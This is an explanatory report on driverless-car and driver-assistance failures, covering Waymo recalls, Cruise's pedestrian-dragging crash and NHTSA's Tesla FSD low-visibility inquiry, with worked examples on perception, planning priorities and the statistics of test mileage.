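From December 2022 to December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, injuring no one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions either to how the automated driving system detected the barriers or to how it responded after detecting them.

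The 16 collisions could include two different faults. The software may have failed to detect a chain, which is a perception failure, or it may have detected the chain but misclassified it or planned badly. Waymo did not disclose how the software classified any of the barriers.

Chains are difficult to detect partly because they are thin. If a lidar's beams are 0.1° apart, neighbouring beams are about 5 cm apart at 30 metres, so a chain 2 cm thick would reflect only some of the beams aimed near it. Software that discards stray points as noise might discard these too. Adding thousands of labelled chains to the training data would then have little effect, because the software would remove the points before they reached the classifier. This is only one possible explanation, and it would not account for a collision with a solid gate.

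NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven of the collisions. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. The company said it had already identified the problem through its own safety process and was working on updates when the inquiry began. It released the final update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26. Waymo said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no figures. The last collision occurred on December 11, when the rollout may have been incomplete, and Waymo did not specify whether that car had the update.

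The record does not show whether a lack of training examples caused the collisions. Chains across a road are uncommon, so that explanation is plausible. But Waymo could have staged such barriers on a closed course, and the final update came almost two years after the first collision on NHTSA's list. The delay may mean that the problem was harder to fix than a lack of examples, or only that Waymo gave it a low priority because nobody had been hurt.

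### A utility pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024) reports that the poles lining the alley stood at street level inside yellow lines.

The software had detected the pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, explains that the company's perception system could assign such an object a "low damage score". Waymo did not define the term, but it presumably means an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, it serves the same purpose as the severity filters described earlier and can also screen out a real hazard.

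Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision to be possible:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

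Because all four conditions had to coincide, the wrong score could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the software scored one pole in 100 too low, and each of the other three conditions held independently for one pole in 20. A fleet would then pass about 800,000 poles for each one it was liable to hit, and would score about 8,000 of them too low. Engineers would therefore find the fault far sooner by checking the scores directly than by waiting for collisions.

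*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a safety blog post, asks how low scores for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Road testing may have missed the fault because the full combination of circumstances was rare, but that doesn't explain why nobody noticed the scores.

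Waymo began installing new software eight days after the Phoenix crash and finished within a week. It also added the missing road edges to its maps, and every car was using a corrected map by June 6. Either change might have prevented the crash, so together they give some protection if one fails elsewhere.

The one documented gap in data was the road edge missing from the map, not a gap in the training data. Correcting the map of one alley protects cars there but does not improve the perception system's handling of poles in other alleys. The reason for the low score remains unknown. Waymo's training data almost certainly included utility poles, which are common on American streets, but may have had few examples of poles standing in the drivable part of a road. A wrongly set rule or threshold could also explain the low score, and would be quicker to correct than a gap in the training data.

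### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup was at an angle and stuck out partly into the lane on the right. The front left corner of a Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

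According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, the company's software may have incorrectly predicted the movement of a towed pickup. A towed vehicle usually follows the one in front, but this pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle and kept traveling to one side of the tow truck's path.

Waymo did not describe the path its software predicted, but a simple example shows how such an error could arise. Suppose the tow truck travels straight ahead at 10 metres per second, with the pickup angled at 10° to the road. If the software predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it pointed, the prediction would include a sideways speed of about 1.7 metres per second. After two seconds, the predicted position would be wrong by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The planner might then treat the space the pickup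 would occupy as empty.

The second collision is good evidence of a systematic error. If the software failed at random on one encounter in 1,000, the chance of two failures in a row would be one in a million. It is much more likely that both cars applied the same learned or written rule to nearly the same input and got the same wrong answer. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but cars in a fleet run the same software, so they all share its blind spots.

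Waymo started installing an update on December 20 and finished on January 12, 2024. It described such a combination of vehicles as exceptionally rare, which makes this the most plausible case of a gap in training data among Waymo's three recalls. But the company has not confirmed this, and a hand-written assumption that towed vehicles follow the vehicle in front would have failed in the same way. The quick repair does not identify the cause either. Nine days was too short to collect many more examples from the road, so Waymo presumably used its two recordings, simulated variations of them or a changed rule.

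An earlier recall suggests that rarity may be only part of the explanation. Cruise reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that its software could, in rare circumstances, mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. Cruise had installed a fix by March 25, 2023. Both companies thus had trouble with two linked bodies that point in different directions. If a prediction system represents every vehicle as a single rigid box, more recordings of tow trucks may help less than better describing how the two parts move together.

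### A pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath, as software engineer Luu describes in notes on the company's official investigation. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured but survived.

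Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's software had recognised her as a pedestrian, and the errors that led to the dragging came later.

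Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three technical failures from Exponent's analysis. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and estimated its own position incorrectly. As a result, it moved when it should have stayed still.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over a fault in their Collision Detection Subsystem. According to the company's explanation, quoted by NHTSA, the subsystem could make a car try to pull out of traffic after a collision when it should stay still. This could happen after the car hit a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path.

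Pulling over is normally a fallback after a minor collision, because the roadside is often safer than a traffic lane for the car's passengers and the vehicles behind it. But this is safe only if nothing is under or against the car, and in San Francisco the software had just lost the information it needed to check. A cautious rule could have used the information that remained. If a tracked pedestrian disappears at the moment of an impact, the software should treat her as possibly under the car until someone has looked.

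California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because Cruise, by its own account, had failed to disclose at a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the company paused its driverless fleet two days later. According to NHTSA (2023), Cruise sent a software update to its supervised test cars. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

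Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 200 million miles, about the distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered, would have 2 to 20 such collisions. This kind of collision could therefore be missing from a developer's recordings and still recur in a large fleet. The tenfold range also shows that Cruise had little evidence for its estimate.

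A shortage of training examples may have contributed, since few recordings can exist of a person lying under the front of a driverless car, but it probably doesn't explain the whole failure. More pictures of people on the ground would not have corrected the car's estimate of its own position, and pulling over after a collision was a design choice. These causes can't be separated much further using the public record. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the two commissioned reports, notes that Exponent's is redacted, and Stanford CIS (2024) describes the redactions as heavy.

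### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. Despite its name, a human must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) identified four crashes that occurred after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. By March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes and one death, and had upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

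NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, reports that in the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning is of little use. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres per second. If an alert comes one second before impact and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits the obstacle before the driver brakes.

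In fog or glare, even a model trained on millions of images of cars may miss an ordinary car because the picture contains too little information to show it. If fog halves a car's contrast with its background every 25 metres, the contrast at 100 metres is a sixteenth of its normal value. In strong glare, the relevant pixels may hold no trace of the car. With an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on a motorway, the picture may by contrast be sharp, but the model can't interpret it.

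An object detector also reports only what it finds, so if it finds nothing in a washed-out part of the picture, it may produce no low-confidence answer that could trigger a check, and the planner may treat that part of the road as empty. Detecting unfamiliar input would not necessarily help, because low sun is common, and a picture full of glare can closely resemble thousands of training pictures and still hide a vehicle. The software instead has to judge whether it can detect objects far enough ahead for the car's speed, and it can be confidently wrong about that too.

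### Tesla's account and the case for radar

Tesla told NHTSA that it had improved the warning system. It started developing an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

Tesla also claimed on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of vision in glare. NHTSA cites the call in the document that closed the preliminary stage of its inquiry. The name suggests that the software uses raw sensor readings instead of finished pictures, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. It would not help in thick dust, where little light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed its update to the warning system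 or which vehicles had it.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the decision to drop radar in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He argued that cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful signal, and that people also drive with eyes and a brain. The first argument has some force, because false radar detections can cause needless braking. The second is weaker, because people also crash in fog, and a careful driver who can't see slows down. NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to do this.

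The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) notes that competitors and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough in poor visibility. Radar could have supplied information that the cameras lacked, but it might not have prevented these nine crashes. Uber's test car in Tempe had radar, and its software still misjudged Elaine Herzberg's path.

### What NHTSA has asked about the training data

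On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which is unusual in asking directly about a possible data gap. For two versions of the warning software, the agency asked how large the training, validation and test sets were and how many examples in each showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for ten random training examples of every condition that triggers a warning, the software's threshold for warning, and counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases.

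The answers could help distinguish several explanations. Very few examples of dust would point to a gap in the data. If there are many examples but the model still misses a high proportion of cases, the images may lack the necessary information or the model may be poor. If the model usually scores degraded scenes higher than clear ones but just below the warning threshold, Tesla may have accepted more missed warnings in exchange for fewer false alarms.

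NHTSA seems to be considering this last possibility. It asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they cause, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also miss real warnings.

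Another request concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. The title alone is not evidence that Tesla's engineers believed radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

If the cameras never captured enough light from the vehicle ahead, training the software on more pictures from the same cameras would not enable it to detect that vehicle. The necessary information is missing from the input, like the unrecorded intensive care in the pneumonia data. More examples could still teach the software to recognise when its view is poor and to warn earlier. A lack of training examples could therefore explain the missing warnings in some crashes, even where it doesn't explain the failure to detect the vehicle.

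The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD in use, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It has also asked for the miles driven with FSD each month, since calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles requires knowing how far those vehicles drove with the system on.

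| Date | Step in the inquiry |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles |
| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests, with answers due on August 12 |
| August 6, 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight answers to September 23 |

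NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) lists the eight late answers, which include those about the radar document, the details of each crash and the reduction of false alarms. It did not extend the deadline for the questions about training data. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, lists no recall from this inquiry.

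The public may never see Tesla's answers about its training data. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested secrecy for an entire later response, so no public version exists.

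## Vehicles that misjudged what a scene required

A vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. From December 2025 to November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls, mostly for such failures. Its driverless cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes, and one pulled into a junction after a police officer had signalled it to stop. Waymo reported a collision only in the police officer incident, and by its own figures its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

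### Wrong predictions and wrong priorities

Planning software has to choose an action while the situation is still uncertain. A standard method is to pick the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(situation) × cost of the action in that situation

Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus. Either children are boarding, with probability p, or the bus is waiting for the car to move. Driving on carries a penalty of 100 if children are boarding, and staying put carries a penalty of 1 if the car is in the way. Otherwise there is no penalty. Driving on is then the better choice only if 100p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below about 1%.

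The car could still drive past boarding children for either of two reasons. The software might put p at 0.5%, which would be a confident error. Or it might put p at a reasonable 60% but use badly chosen penalties, such as 2 for being in the way and 1 for passing the children. Driving on would then have the lower expected penalty whenever p was below about 67%, so the car would go even though the software rated boarding as more likely than not. Training on more pictures of school buses might correct the first fault but not the second.

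Waymo has not published how its software weighs such choices, and a model trained end to end may contain no explicit penalties. Waymo's recalls also involve two causes outside this scheme. The software can drop an instruction it was following correctly, and a person advising the car can be wrong.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo describes how its cars failed to do so. The cars stopped or began to stop for the buses, then drove on before the signals had ended. The software has features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that it might be blocking the bus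 or another priority vehicle, and drive it out of the way.

These features had not caused the problem until a software release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Because of the new predictions, the older features acted as if the car were in the way when it should have stayed where it was.

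The repair Waymo describes changes the software's priorities, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying still for a bus with active signals. This is safer than correcting only the predictions, because it protects the children even when the software wrongly predicts that the bus driver wants to move. It still depends on the software recognising the signals.

The first known case was on September 22, 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between November 5 and 17. It counted 12 citations and no collisions. School officials recorded more cases, with 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.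 In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

The violations continued, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's explanation that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

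NHTSA has not yet found that the repair was inadequate. Its statement that most of the incidents came after the repair shows that the repair did not end the violations, but not that it had no effect, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If 10 incidents had occurred in those two months and 15 in the following twelve, most would have come after the repair, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%.

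Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the company's first known case, and because schools are closed for much of the summer. Months earlier, the safety researcher Philip Koopman had written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had failed to fully address the problem.

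### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one violation after the repair had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the opposite side of an undivided road to pick up children. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

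The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

The question suggests that this was a known unknown, which the software referred to a person, but Waymo may have its cars ask about every such bus. Either way, the car stopped and asked for help, as one would want, and the check failed because the person was wrong. As of its March 2026 account, the NTSB had not determined why. The assistant may have had a poor picture, misread the question or made a slip.

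A designer can allow for such mistakes by treating the answer as evidence and not as a fact. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 70%, and assistants are right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the probability to

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 11%

With the sensible penalties for error from the earlier example, the car should move only when the probability that children are boarding is below about 1%, so it should stay where it is. A second "No" from another assistant would lower that probability to 0.6% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same blurred picture would not.

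The NTSB is also investigating other passings in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency later added one from March 25. The NTSB has not said whether a remote assistant played a part in either.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, states that the defect may cause a car on faster roads to slow but not stop when it detects such water. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

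Waymo did not explain why the car kept going. Its designers may have wanted to keep it from stopping in fast traffic, where another driver could rear-end it. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for many hazards, such as loose gravel or a shallow puddle, but a slower car can still lose control in deep water.

Slowing would have been a useful first step if a second decision had followed. With moderate braking of 4 m/s², a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 10 metres from 20 mph. A car that slowed early could therefore examine the water from much closer and still stop at its edge.

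Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain without changing how a car responds to water it encounters. Such a limit works only if the company correctly predicts which roads will flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those may have been slower streets that the restriction didn't cover, or faster ones where the forecast was wrong.

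The company described the restriction as interim and said it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA reminded the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in three separate periods of 2026, and the company restricted its freeway driving each time.

| Dates | Known incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars detect and respond to closures |
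| May 18 | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| October 1 to November 9 | 11 | Stopped freeway service everywhere while it develops a repair |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes the first two groups. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs that closed the ramps, and drove past them into construction zones that road crews had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

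The software that drove between the cones had probably detected each one as an object to avoid, but had not treated the row as a boundary. If cones stand 15 metres apart, every gap is wide enough for a car, and a planner steering the car away from a slow lorry could treat the empty lane behind the cones as the safest space on the road. People working in that lane would not expect traffic.

Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his Waymo robotaxi sped up in a construction zone despite signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased the car, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave him three free rides, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

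The June update was meant to help the software recognize construction zones, prioritize them over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also made changes to keep cars away from planned closures and to give remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began to resume freeway service on June 25.

The incidents resumed in October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break (The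 Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, usually so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

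On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work, including around construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, and on November 19 it filed recall 26E086 for its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, keeping the cars off freeways was still the only remedy.

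Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, but TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes construction zones as a daily feature of American freeways. Both claims have some merit because closures are common, but each has its own arrangement of signs, cones, vehicles and workers, which makes them part of the long tail. That does little to excuse Waymo, which chose to offer freeway rides and could expect to meet some unusual closure almost every day.

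The counts don't show whether the problem grew or shrank over the year. That would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, and whether Waymo counts three cars in one closure as one incident or three.

### An officer hidden by traffic

The fifth recall, 26E087, also covers 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account of the crash behind it. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. In a shorter statement in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo also said that the car had followed an officer's directions before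 something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo sent to the regulator that month. It probably describes the same collision, although the exact day is redacted. The crash happened in Austin at 8 mph, within the operational design domain, and injured nobody. A police officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and then proceeded once the cross traffic cleared, and did not mention an order to stop. Anyone who read only that report would probably attribute the crash to a failure to yield.

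The software seems to have applied the order to stop only while the officer was visible. Uber's software in Tempe similarly lost information when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. Losing sight of the officer is weak evidence that the order has ended. Suppose such orders last 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. If the officer is hidden for three seconds, the chance that the order still holds is e^(−3/30), or about 90%.

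An order that never expired, however, would keep the car stopped after the officer left. The software needs a condition for canceling the order, such as a new signal from the officer, or a working traffic light and no sign of police for some time. If neither applies, the car can ask a remote assistant. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. The published accounts don't describe the condition the update uses.

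### Which failures were confident errors

None of the accounts gives the probabilities that the software assigned, so the last column of this table rests on inference.

| Failure | Cause | Confident error? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Unrecognised scene | Probably |
| Cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Unrecognised scene, badly ranked goals or both | Too little information |
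| Cars entered closed lanes in October and November | Not published | Too little information |
| Cars moved off to avoid obstructing school buses | Badly ranked goals, triggered by a wrong prediction | Possibly |
| A car slowed but drove into floodwater | Badly ranked goals | Probably not |
| A car moved off after losing sight of an officer | Forgotten instruction | Probably not |
| A car passed a school bus on a remote assistant's advice | Human mistake | No |

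The Phoenix incidents are the best candidates for confident errors. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, and it doesn't mention any of them slowing down or requesting help. Five of the six incidents happened on the same day, which suggests a shared error rather than chance. But if the detector never registered the signs, just as Tesla's cameras lost sight of vehicles in glare, it gave no wrong answer that could have had a confidence score.

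The wording of the school-bus recall is more ambiguous. Waymo wrote that the software determined that the car "may be impeding" the bus, which could mean that it acted on a possibility. If so, the main fault was in the software's priorities, with its prediction a minor one. The flood recall uses similar wording, describing the water the car detected as "potentially untraversable". That sounds like a known unknown, a danger that the software detected but gave too little weight. The software could also have been wrongly confident that the water was shallow, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests this.

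In the case of the officer, the car would have moved off even if every detection had been correct, because the missing information was something the software had detected a few seconds earlier, so a better-calibrated classifier would not have prevented the error.

### Why a repair may miss the next variant

Waymo's school-bus repair removed one reason for a car to drive on, but there are others. On January 12, a car drove on because of a remote assistant's answer. According to NHTSA, the car in the incident that prompted its first inquiry in October 2025 came from a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it. A car in that position has to recognise the bus from the side or the front, possibly without a clear view of the stop arm. If it doesn't identify the signals, it won't apply a rule about what to do when they are active.

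The June freeway repair had a similar limit. Two of its improvements, slower driving and a better response to emergency vehicles, applied when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone. If the software failed to recognise a closure, neither would take effect. The repair may not have covered the traffic break in San Francisco, because the DMV described police vehicles but no construction zone around the car.

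The number of variants grows quickly with the number of features that can differ. If a closure has five features, such as its markers, its position on the road, the lighting, the nearby traffic and the presence of workers, and each can take four forms, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. The 13 incidents of April and May could have covered at most 13 of them. A trained model doesn't need an example of every combination, since it can apply what it learned from one closure to others that it represents similarly. But developers can't easily tell in advance which closures those are, and slice discovery can only group cases that somebody has recorded.

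A broad rule can cover more situations than a list of examples. The rule "never cross a row of cones" would have kept the Bay Area cars out of the closed lanes in any light or traffic. However, a worker sometimes waves drivers through the cones, and a car that followed the rule would then block the road. The rule therefore needs an exception, which works only if the software reads the worker's gesture correctly.

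Hogan's response to his first traffic break is closer to what a developer would want. He didn't understand the situation, but he handled it safely by slowing down and staying behind the police. The software equivalent is to default to caution when other road users or officials behave strangely. This would add needless delays, and an unexpectedly slow car is also a hazard on a freeway, so the developer has to set the threshold for triggering it as carefully as for any other alarm.

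Fixing one problem can also cause a failure somewhere else. The school-bus problem began with an update to how the software predicted other road users' intentions. If Waymo had tested that update only on how well it predicted their movements, it might have measured an improvement and missed the effect on cars waiting beside a school bus.

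## Estimating and rehearsing situations not yet met

A repair can miss the next variant of a problem because nobody has recorded that variant yet. Developers can still estimate how much they haven't seen and rehearse some of it in simulation. The most direct evidence of safety, though, is distance driven without a serious crash.

### What test driving can prove

Suppose a car has a chance p of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If no fatal crash has occurred, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made this clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

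e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after a million miles without a fatal crash, the rate could still be as high as three per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far without a death. They also considered harder questions, all at 95% confidence.

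| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect, and by the same formula a death rate half that of human drivers would take about 1.1 billion.

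When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. That row applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo's miles come from many software releases. Almost none of the earlier miles were driven on the release that led its cars to drive past school buses.

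In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat mileage as the only evidence about a car, although no company would build one without taking many precautions first. The objection is fair, but the conclusion then depends on how much confidence those precautions justify. Suppose a car's death rate is either the human rate or a tenth of it. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who was 50% confident in the lower rate at the start should be 73% confident, and someone who was 90% confident should be 96% confident. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

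### Estimating how many surprises remain

Mileage limits how often harm occurs, but it doesn't show how many kinds of situation a developer has yet to meet. The Good-Turing estimate addresses that. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while working on the German Enigma code, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). The formula is

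chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 of them are each the only example of their type, the next unusual event has about a 3% chance of being a new type.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. Suppose we take one event out of the log. If none of the other 9,999 events is of the same type, the event would have looked new when it arrived. This is true of exactly 300 of the 10,000 events, so 3% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next event will be of a new type.

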